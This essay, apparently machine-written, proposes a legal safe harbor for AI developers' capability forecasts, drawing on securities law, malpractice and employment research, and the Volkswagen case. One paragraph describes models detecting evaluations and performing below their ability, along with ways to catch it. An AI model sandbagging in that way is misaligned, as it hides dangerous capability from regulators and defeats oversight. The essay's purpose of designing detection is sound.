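| Did the finished model reach the trigger? | The regulator |
| Did the approval cover this kind of run? | The developer |
| Did the developer follow the procedure? | The developer |
| Did it complete its file before training? | The developer |
| Did it know that its forecast was too low? | The regulator |
| Did it report the miss and take on the duties once it knew? | The developer, but the regulator must prove any claim that it knew earlier |

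The regulator should have to prove that the forecast was wrong, because it is seeking a fine and can order a test of the model. The developer's own report of the model's score will usually be enough proof.

The developer should prove the next three points because it has the evidence. For instance, it knows how much compute went to reinforcement learning, so it can show that the run stayed within the terms of the approval. If the regulator had to prove a departure from the procedure, a developer with poor records would be better off than one with good records. An independent auditor's confirmation should normally satisfy the regulator unless the regulator can point to a specific departure. Checking the date of the file by comparing hashes takes minutes.

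The regulator should have to support any accusation that a developer was dishonest about its forecast, because the accusation is serious and no developer can prove that everyone involved believed the forecast. To support it, the regulator needs access to staff and internal messages. If the developer has deliberately destroyed messages, the regulator should be free to assume that they were unfavorable to the developer.

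The first four questions depend mostly on scores and documents, but the fifth may require weeks of interviews. Asking it after the first four avoids those interviews when a claim has already failed.

### Measuring the finished model

Even the first question can be hard to answer. Suppose the hacking benchmark has 100 tasks and a model has an independent 74% chance of completing each one, just under the trigger. In a single run, it will score 78% or more about 21% of the time. The average of ten runs will be that high only about 0.2% of the time. The law should therefore fix the number of runs in advance and use their average score.

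Better tools can also raise a model's score long after its release. Suppose a model scores 72% with the prompts and tools attached to the forecast, and a year later a new program for running AI agents raises its score to 79%.

Measuring with the old tools is fairer to the developer, which made its forecast for a particular test and used the same tools on the smaller runs. But the result does not show what a criminal could do with the model today. A rule requiring the old tools would also give developers a reason to specify weak ones.

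A regulator that tests a model with the best current tools gets a better idea of the danger. But judging the forecast by that result holds the developer responsible for what other people invented later. Many sound forecasts would eventually count as misses, and two identical models could get different verdicts because the regulator tested one of them a year later.

The law should use the score with current tools to decide whether the duties apply, and the score with the forecast's tools to decide whether the developer needs an excuse for its forecast. In this case the developer would take on the duties because its model scored 79% with current tools, but it would face no fine because the model stayed below 75% with the forecast's tools.

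That is acceptable only if the procedure sets a minimum standard for the tools, such as the best tools that were public or in use at the company when it filed. The procedure could also require an allowance for improvements expected before release. Adding 0.2 to the log-odds in the invented example would raise the upper bound from 74.7% to about 78%, so even a modest allowance could trigger the duties.

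A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. System cards, the reports developers publish about new models, have described signs of this. If a model performs below its ability, its low score can hide a missed forecast. Testers can make the tasks look more like ordinary work, or train a copy of the model on similar tasks to see whether its score jumps. A low score should not end the inquiry if the model has carried out harder attacks elsewhere.

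A high score is harder to produce by accident, but it can happen if the benchmark's tasks leaked into the training data. The developer controls that data, so it should have to prove the leak and show a lower score on fresh tasks of similar difficulty. The duties should apply until it does.

If testers try twenty combinations of prompts and tools and report the best result, some of that result will be luck. They should rerun the best combination from scratch and use the second score.

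### What securities law does about wrong projections

US courts have dealt for decades with companies whose predictions proved wrong. Investors who lose money often claim that a company's sales or profit projections were fraudulent, and two safe harbors limit those claims.

The older one is Rule 175 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a projection in certain official filings does not count as fraudulent "unless it is shown" that the company made or reaffirmed it without a reasonable basis, or disclosed it other than in good faith. The challenger therefore carries the burden of proof. The rule also protects the assumptions that a company discloses with its projection. *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024), from the law firm Venable, explains that the rule does not cover press releases, or spoken statements that the company has not affirmed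 in a filing.

Courts and defendants rarely relied on the SEC's 1979 safe harbor rules, except in the Seventh Circuit, according to FindLaw's *Application Of The Safe Harbor For Forward-Looking Statements*. One reason may be that defendants still had to argue about what was reasonable.

Congress added stronger protection in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. Under the version in the U.S. Code, a company is not liable in a private lawsuit over a material projection if either of these conditions holds:

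- It identified the statement as forward-looking and added "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could make the result differ.
- The investors fail to prove that an executive officer made or approved the statement with actual knowledge that it was false or misleading.

In *Slayton v. American Express*, a 2010 appeals court ruling available on FindLaw, American Express failed the first test but passed the second. It had lost $182 million on high-yield debt in the first quarter of 2001. In early May, its chief executive, Kenneth Chenault, learned that more losses were likely. When he asked how large they would be, a colleague replied, "We really don't know enough to even give you a range." On 15 May the company still repeated its forecast that losses for the rest of the year would be "substantially lower" than in the first quarter. In July it announced a loss of $826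 million, partly from a decision to move to safer investments.

The court found the company's warning about "potential deterioration in the high-yield sector" too vague. The company had used the same wording since at least January, although its executives had since learned much more about the problem. But the investors had not alleged enough to show that the executives knew the forecast was misleading. Chenault had ordered an investigation, an estimate of $400 million in losses had "stunned" him, and the company had published the results promptly. The judges called it a close case.

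Other courts have examined whether a warning is specific and true. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled that a company cannot rely on a warning that something might happen if it already has, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2015). Similarly, a warning that reinforcement learning "might" raise a model's score would not protect a developer that had already seen it do so.

The harder problem is that the two conditions are alternatives, so the Act, read literally, protects a company that knows its forecast is false if its warnings are good enough. In a case against Tesla, investors alleged that a factory manager had told Elon Musk in 2016 that there was "zero chance" of making 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of 2017. In May 2017 Tesla said that its preparations were "on track" to reach that rate at some point in the year, and in November it admitted that it would miss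 that target. Judge Collins (2021), in *Gregory Wochos v. Tesla, Inc*, wrote that if a company's warnings are meaningful, investors cannot defeat the protection merely by alleging that it knew the goal was unlikely. The court upheld the dismissal. It also noted that the Act does not protect false statements about present or past facts, even when a company combines them with a forecast.

Judges have been uneasy about the safe harbor for years. In 2005, a federal appeals court called the Act a "curious statute" that grants, within limits, "a license to defraud", as LexBlog recounts. Rosen (2007), in *The Statutory Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements*, counted 21 appeals court decisions and nearly 230 district court decisions on the safe harbor, and courts still disagreed about knowingly false forecasts. Among legal scholars, Das (2011) contends in *A License to Lie* that warnings do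 not protect a forecast the speaker knows to be false, while *Cleaning the Murky Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements* treats adequate warnings as a complete defense. The American Express court asked Congress to clarify whether warnings protect a company that leaves out a major risk it knows about.

### What a forecasting law should borrow

A forecasting law should not let warnings excuse a miss. An investor who reads a warning can decide not to buy the shares, but a warning that a forecast might be wrong gives the public no way to protect the model from theft. The 1995 Act also limits only private lawsuits, so the SEC can still act against a company that lied. Under a forecasting law, however, the regulator's fine is the main penalty, so a developer that escaped it might face no penalty at all.

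Warnings also tend to get longer without getting more useful. SEC chair Paul Atkins has called companies' lists of risks "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers", according to Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026). He thinks companies list generic hazards partly to qualify for safe harbors.

The safe harbor doesn't need Rule 175's requirement of a reasonable basis, because the approved procedure already defines a reasonable basis. The good-faith requirement and the actual-knowledge test are worth keeping.

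The law could define knowledge by adapting a standard that the SEC proposed in the American Express case and both sides accepted. Under that standard, a forecast implies that the speaker believes it, has a reasonable basis for it, and knows of no undisclosed facts that seriously undermine it. A speaker who knows that any of these is untrue misleads people. The signers of the invented forecast would have to believe that the model had at most a 5% chance of reaching the trigger, but they could still think that it might.

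Under the 1995 Act, only what executive officers knew counts. A forecasting law should also count what was known by the people who signed the forecast and those who supervised the tests and the statistical fit, because executives may never read the results. It shouldn't count what every employee thought, because in a large company someone will have guessed the actual result.

Investors usually have to allege specific facts supporting a strong inference of dishonesty before they can see internal documents. Those in the American Express case relied entirely on one newspaper article. A regulator would have the developer's file from the start, so it doesn't need such a strict standard. The regulator should also give less weight to motive. The American Express court counted the lack of an alleged motive in the executives' favor, but under a forecasting law every developer has a financial reason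 to forecast low.

The 1995 Act creates no duty to update a projection, but a forecasting law needs one. The Act does, however, withhold protection for projections about a company's business if a court or agency has found in the previous three years that the company violated the antifraud rules. A similar exclusion would be appropriate for a developer that had filed a dishonest forecast.

### Three versions of the invented case

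Suppose the finished model averages 78% over ten runs of the benchmark, using the tools described in the forecast. The regulator has proved that the developer missed its forecast, and the outcome of the claim then depends on what else happened.

**The developer followed the procedure and gave notice after the checkpoint.** It reported the checkpoint's score of 68% within three working days and took on the duties for the rest of the run. The regulator reruns the original fit, gets 64% and 74.7%, and finds that the hashes match. Before training began, nobody who worked on the forecast had evidence that it was too low.

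The developer keeps its protection and pays no fine for the part of the run it completed without the duties. SB 1047's error clause similarly rewarded prompt reporting. If the developer had given notice but not performed the duties, it would owe a fine for that failure, since the safe harbor excuses only the forecast. By the end of the run, 78% was not very surprising. The revised central forecast of 74% gave the model about a 6% chance of reaching 78% with the smaller standard error of 0.15, and about a 22% chance with the original 0.3.

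**An internal team had forecast 80%, and the developer ignored it.** This developer should lose its claim. The internal forecast sharply contradicted the official one, which gave the model only about a 0.4% chance of reaching 80%. The procedure required the developer to put the internal forecast in its file and answer it in writing before training. It did neither, so the claim fails on the third question, and the regulator does not have to prove dishonesty. A missing log can be a minor gap, but without a written answer there is no reliable evidence that the signers considered the warning.

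Suppose instead that the procedure said nothing about dissenting forecasts. The team's prediction alone would not prove that the signers knew better, so the regulator would have to find out what the prediction was based on. If the team had only used a steeper curve, the signers could honestly disagree and keep their protection. But if the team had found, and told the signers, that the planned training data contained far more code than the smaller runs' data, then the signers knew a fact that seriously undermined their forecast and did not disclose it, and the developer should pay. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Omnicare*, a 2015 case about statements of opinion. As JD Supra's *Omnicare and the "Reasonable Investor" Standard for Statements of Opinion* explains, leaving out a lawyer's warning could make an honestly held opinion misleading.

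**The developer left out a smaller run.** As in the earlier example, it reported the 10^25 run that scored 31% but not the one that scored 35%. This developer also loses, because the procedure required averaging the two, which would have put the upper bound at 78%, over the trigger. Even a second score of 32% would have put the bound over the trigger, at about 75.5%. The developer loses whether an engineer hid the run or forgot it, because it did not follow the procedure and the error changed the outcome.

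Not every omission should have this effect. Suppose the missing run was a second model at 10^23 operations that scored 12%, while the reported one scored 10%. Including it would have lowered the upper bound to about 72%. If the developer forgot the run and promptly corrected the file, the regulator should excuse the mistake. A developer that left the run out on purpose should lose its protection, even though the omission did not help it, because it signed a list of runs it knew to be false. That list describes past facts, and even the 1995 Act does not protect false statements about those.

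### An unlikely score and what it proves

The original forecast gave the model only about a 1.2% chance of scoring 78% or more, but such an unlikely result does not prove that the developer was careless. Among twenty sound and independent forecasts like this one, there would be about a 22% chance that at least one model scored that high. A regulator would review only the missed forecasts, because the other developers would have no reason to claim the safe harbor.

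The result is better evidence against the method. Suppose the regulator had thought there was a 10% chance that a new training technique was adding 0.5 to the log-odds of large models, as in the earlier example. With that technique, the chance of scoring 78% or more would be about 28% instead of 1.2%. After seeing the score, the regulator should raise its estimate from 10% to

(0.10 × 0.28) / (0.10 × 0.28 + 0.90 × 0.012) ≈ 72%

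The starting figure of 10% is a guess, but even a much lower one would justify a review. The regulator should compare the finished model's training with that of the smaller runs, ask other developers whether their models are also scoring above their forecasts, and run new backtests. The score is 2.25 standard errors above the central forecast, below the three that would justify an urgent suspension, so other developers can keep using the method during the review.

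The first developer should keep its protection even if the review finds a fault in the method, just as it would after an ordinary revision during the run. If a surprising enough result ended protection, developers would lose it for the largest misses even when they had done everything the law required. The case should reopen only if the review finds new evidence about the developer itself, such as an unregistered run or a message showing that the signers already knew about the new technique's effect.

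## Detecting and limiting box-ticking

A developer can meet every condition of a safe harbor and still forecast badly. This kind of box-ticking takes three forms.

Staff may follow the steps without trying to forecast well. Suppose the approved procedure requires 40 hours of prompt work on each smaller model, and a bored engineer spends most of them rerunning one prompt. The file would still show 40 hours of work. If this happens with the 10^25 model in the invented example, it scores 31% instead of the 36% that a serious effort would have produced. If the other models' scores are unaffected, the central forecast is 64% instead of 73%.

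A developer may also try every option the procedure permits and file the one that gives the lowest forecast, and its staff may work hard at this.

A developer may stop looking for better forecasting methods because the approved one already protects it. This will not show up in any single file, since the developer has done everything the procedure requires. The knowledge test makes the temptation stronger, because a developer loses protection if it knew its forecast was too low. It therefore has a reason not to build a tool that might reveal the error.

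### Picking the lowest fit

Suppose the procedure permits three equations, two ways of weighting outliers and two rules about which checkpoints to include. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 acceptable fits. Suppose also that their central forecasts scatter around 64% with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the fits are independent and follow a normal distribution, the lowest of the twelve will on average be 1.63 standard deviations below the middle:

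64 − 1.63 × 4 ≈ 57.5%

A developer that runs all twelve forecasts and files the lowest reduces its reported forecast by 6.5 percentage points without breaking a rule. With the standard error of 0.3 in log-odds, the 95% upper bound falls from 74.7% to about 69%.

The invented developer gains nothing from this, because its bound was already below the trigger. A developer whose twelve fits average 71% would gain. Its upper bound should be about 80%, so it should take on the duties. But the lowest of its fits will typically be about 64.5%, and using that fit puts the bound just under the 75% trigger. The developer can then train without the duties, although its model has about a 25% chance of reaching the trigger.

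Real fits are not independent, because they all use the same smaller runs. If one of those runs scored too low by chance, most of the twelve forecasts will be too low. If ρ is the correlation between any two fits, the lowest is on average

64 − 1.63 × 4 × √(1 − ρ)

| Correlation between fits | Average lowest forecast | Drop from 64% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.5% | 6.5 points |
| 0.5 | 59.4% | 4.6 points |
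| 0.8 | 61.1% | 2.9 points |
| 0.95 | 62.5% | 1.5 points |

A developer choosing among the twelve fits can exploit only the differences between them, which an inspector can measure by running all twelve. An error that all the fits share can still make the forecast wrong.

A scatter of 4 points is not an extreme assumption, since the three equations tried earlier on the invented developer's scores had a wider spread, giving 64%, 55% and 51%. More options would make the problem worse, increasing the average drop to 9 points with 50 independent fits instead of 12.

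Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) show in *(Mis)Fitting* how many such options there are. They fitted scaling laws to three collections of training runs while varying the equation, the learning rate, the range of model sizes, the checkpoints, the starting values for the search and the fitting software. Every one of these decisions affected the fitted law, by an amount that was hard to predict. On one collection, four of five ways of choosing the starting values gave much the same curve, but on another the most thorough search often gave the result furthest from the best-known published law.

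They mostly compared the model size that each law recommended for a given amount of compute, so their results do not show how much a hacking score would change. A developer who forecasts in two steps, from compute to loss and then from loss to score, also chooses the text on which to measure loss. Lourie and colleagues found that changing this text could reverse which of two sets of training data looked better for a task.

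Outsiders would struggle to detect box-ticking in published research. Of the 51 scaling-law papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, only 28 described how they fitted the curve and only 19 shared their analysis code.

### Doctors, employers and diesel cars

No law yet has a safe harbor for capability forecasts, so evidence on how people behave under one has to come from other fields.

American doctors' groups have long wanted protection from malpractice suits for doctors who follow official clinical guidelines. In *Greatest impact of safe harbor rule may be to improve patient safety* (2014), Kachalia and colleagues reviewed 266 closed malpractice claims in Oregon from 2002 to 2009 and found that a safe harbor rule would have changed the outcome in the doctor's favor in only 1%. Ubel (2014), a physician, puts the number at three claims and adds that another 14 would probably have gone against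 the doctor for not following a guideline.

The effect seems to have been small partly because guidelines covered so few claims. AHRQ, the US health-research agency that funded the project, reports that an existing guideline applied to only 133 of the larger set of 907 claims the project reviewed. Following guidelines would have prevented about 5% of the 907 claims. The researchers also surveyed more than 2,000 health care providers, and 82% of respondents agreed that a safe harbor would make them follow guidelines more closely.

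The Oregon study is useful evidence that a safe harbor does little where the approved procedure doesn't fit the case. It provides no evidence about box-ticking, because the safe harbor was hypothetical and no doctor could have gamed it. The 1% figure also doesn't apply to forecasting, because malpractice claims come from every part of medicine, while every developer who claimed a forecasting safe harbor would have known in advance which procedure to follow, and most would presumably have followed it.

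Research on employment law is more relevant to box-ticking. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) studied a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on job discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly inferred from the mere existence of formal structures, such as grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies, that an employer had not discriminated. They were most likely to do so where the law required them to rule on something they could not observe, such as an employer's motive.

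*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) looked at who won the cases in the same sample. It counted a judge as deferring to a structure if the judge treated it as a sign of fairness without examining whether it worked, or despite strong evidence that it didn't. Each structure a judge deferred to was associated with a drop of about two-thirds in the odds that the employee won anything. The drop was only slightly larger when the judge had examined the structure and found it adequate. By 1999, judges were deferring in more than 35% of district court opinions.

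In one of these cases, a woman said her supervisor had harassed her. Her employer's policy required her to report harassment to her immediate supervisor first, and it did not protect her from retaliation. The court acknowledged both defects but still ruled for the employer, writing that "any reasonable policy will do".

Krieger and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the policies influenced judges or whether judges cited them to justify rulings they had already reached. The sample also leaves out disputes that never produced an opinion.

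A developer's effort to forecast well is about as hard to observe as an employer's motive, so a regulator will be tempted to judge it by the amount of paperwork. Unlike in discrimination cases, though, the regulator can eventually compare the forecast with a test score. Another difference is that a safe harbor deliberately requires the regulator to accept the procedure after a forecast misses. The scrutiny that the judges skipped therefore has to come earlier, when the certifier approves the procedure and when auditors check the file.

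Checks themselves can fail, as Volkswagen's diesel cars show. The company sold about 590,000 vehicles in the United States with software that turned the full pollution controls on only during official emissions tests, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The software recognized a test by monitoring the steering wheel's position, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running (Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*).

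Manufacturers had to test cars already on the road, and the EPA tested a few dozen vehicles a year in its own laboratory. Yacobucci (2015) told Congress in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* that neither program found the problem with Volkswagen's cars. Researchers at West Virginia University found it by measuring emissions on the road. A week after the EPA accused Volkswagen, Bunker (2015) warned all manufacturers in *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing* that the agency might also test cars under any driving conditions reasonably expected in normal use.

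The Volkswagen case shows that repeating a known test will not catch someone who has prepared for it. Because Volkswagen committed fraud, the case is little evidence of how common box-ticking is among honest companies. If a developer's staff deliberately gave the 10^25 model poor prompts, an auditor who reruns the developer's code on the developer's scores will get 64% every time. To find the fault, the auditor has to change the test, for example by writing new prompts or using new hacking tasks.

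### Detailed rules or general principles

A legislature could try to prevent box-ticking by setting fewer specific requirements for developers. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares regulating advanced AI through specific rules, such as "fit a straight line to the log-odds of at least three runs", with regulating it through high-level principles, such as "make the most accurate forecast you reasonably can".

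A specific rule lets a developer know before training whether it has complied, and an inspector can check compliance in an afternoon. But specific rules go out of date, and Schuett and colleagues warn that they can lead to a "box-ticking attitude", like that of the engineer who followed the rule by spending 40 hours on one prompt.

He clearly broke the principle, which is much harder to satisfy without real effort. But to prove it, the regulator would have to interview him and decide how much effort was reasonable. Developers could not be sure in advance how much that was, and after a wrong forecast the regulator would judge them with hindsight.

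Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, under close oversight, and moving toward rules as regulators learn more. They assume, among other things, that the risks are poorly understood, that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, and that developers can handle some uncertainty. The last assumption, if true, weakens the case for a safe harbor, because a safe harbor's main purpose is to remove uncertainty.

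They also say that the right level of detail can differ between requirements, and varying it seems the best way to apply their advice here. The law should use rules for everything that directly enters the calculation, such as the equation, the list of runs and the upper bound, because vague wording there would let developers pick the lowest fit. It could use a principle for what no list can cover, such as whether staff made a real effort to bring out each model's abilities, or noticed what was unusual about the planned run.

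The auditor should judge the developer's effort before training starts. The developer would explain in a few pages why it believes the forecast, and the auditor could send back an obviously empty explanation. Once the run had begun, a weak explanation could count against the developer's next application but not against its protection for this run. A lazy developer would sometimes keep its protection after a wrong forecast, but no one would judge its effort after seeing the result.

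### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest way to stop developers from picking whichever fit gives the lowest forecast is to set the fitting choices before anyone sees a result. Li and colleagues found no clear pattern as to which fitting software gave unusual answers, which suggests that a developer choosing blind would gain little. But a developer working on its fifth model has seen how each setting behaves on its own data, so the regulator should set the defaults. The drawback is that fixed defaults are rigid. If an engineer discovers that the prescribed equation fits the smaller runs badly, the developer must get an exception or file a forecast that its own staff don't believe.

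When a procedure leaves options open, developers could report every permitted fit, and the law could use the average. In the example, that brings the forecast back to 64%. A more cautious law could use the highest fit, but with twelve independent fits the highest would average about 70.5%, with an upper bound near 80%, and the duties would apply to many harmless models. Running the extra fits takes almost no compute. However, reporting every fit covers only choices made after the smaller models exist, because showing the result of a different learning rate would require training them again. Developers would also have a reason to lobby for the permitted list to include equations that give low forecasts.

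Independent re-runs are the best answer to careless or dishonest testing. Auditors already rerun the fit in every file. A government technical institute could go further by testing the smaller models itself with its own prompts and tasks, or by retraining the smallest one from the recipe. In the invented example, retraining the 10^23 model would cost very little, but retraining the 10^25 model would be too expensive to do routinely.

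The institute would do better to re-run every forecast for a frontier model and randomly sample the rest. Sampling keeps the cost down and stops developers from knowing which forecasts will be re-run, but it works badly with so few developers. If the institute picked one forecast in five, a developer that filed one a year would have about a 33% chance of going five years without a re-run. A higher score on the re-run may only mean that the institute's testers are better at prompting, so it should lead to a corrected forecast, and only a large or repeated gap should raise suspicion. If the re-run finishes after training has begun, the developer should treat a higher forecast like a high checkpoint score.

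The duty to disclose contrary internal forecasts helps most with the first form of box-ticking, because an engineer who has to write down their own number has to think about the model. But it also makes people guarded about what they write. Routinely collecting forecasts from named employees, as suggested earlier, reduces that problem and lets the regulator see over several runs who was right. If the employees' forecasts keep beating the official ones, the developer should have to explain why it isn't using what they know.

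Whistleblower protection matters more here than it did with Volkswagen. Outsiders could buy or rent a diesel car and test it, but they can't get a developer's unreleased smaller models. If a developer trained an extra 10^23 FLOP model and hid the result, perhaps only a few engineers would know. The law should protect employees and contractors who report hidden runs, deliberately weak tests or altered records to the regulator, and it should override any confidentiality agreement that forbids such reports. Some reports will be mistaken or malicious, and some will contain training secrets, so the regulator would need staff who can handle them securely. It should investigate before deciding whether to reveal the whistleblower's identity to the developer.

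These remedies do little about developers that stop looking for better methods. To address this, the law could require developers to include a second forecast with each filing, using the method they think is most accurate. The official forecast would still determine whether the duties apply. The regulator would treat the second one like any other internal forecast, so a developer would have to answer a high figure in writing but would not lose its protection because of it. After a few years, the regulator could compare both sets of forecasts with the models' scores and approve a better method if there was one.

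A developer could fill in the second forecast as carelessly as the first. Publishing each developer's accuracy record would give it some reason to be careful. So would making it pay part of the fine after a miss, as under the 80% discount suggested earlier. Withdrawing a failing method also forces developers to find another, but only after the method has let several models through.

### What an inspector would look for

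Some signs of box-ticking are visible in a single file, but the more useful ones appear only when an inspector compares several. They include:

- **Identical files.** The explanation for this year's run repeats last year's word for word, although the training recipe has changed.
- **Errors on one side.** Forecast misses are always underestimates by definition, so the inspector should compare every finished model with its central forecast. About half should score above it. Six in a row would do so by luck only about 1.6% of the time.
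- **The lowest fit every time.** If twelve fits are equally good, the chance that a developer picks the lowest by accident is 1 in 12. For three runs in a row it is 1 in 1,728.
- **Bounds just below the trigger.** A single bound of 74.7% may be honest, as it is in the invented example. A series of them is suspicious.
- **Convenient exclusions.** The developer discarded several of its largest smaller runs, and all of them had high scores.
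- **Uneven effort.** Staff spent fewer hours on prompts for the 10^25 model than for the 10^23 model, which flattens the curve and lowers the forecast.
- **Agreement without discussion.** The employees' own forecasts all match the official one to the nearest point.
- **Nothing ever went wrong.** The file lists no crashed runs and no departures from the procedure, which is hard to believe of any large training project.

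Each sign can have an innocent explanation. If every developer's models keep exceeding their forecasts, a new training technique has probably made the forecasting method outdated, and the developers may have done nothing wrong. The inspector should look at how a developer tests if its models keep exceeding their forecasts while its rivals' models do not.

A warning sign should lead to a deeper re-run but should not by itself affect protection. Otherwise a developer could follow the whole procedure and still lose its safe harbor because its file looked too neat. The regulator can publish the list of warning signs, since developers will guess most of it anyway, but it should keep the exact thresholds secret and change some of the comparisons each year. A developer that knew inspectors looked for six results in a row could easily file one high forecast in every five to avoid detection.
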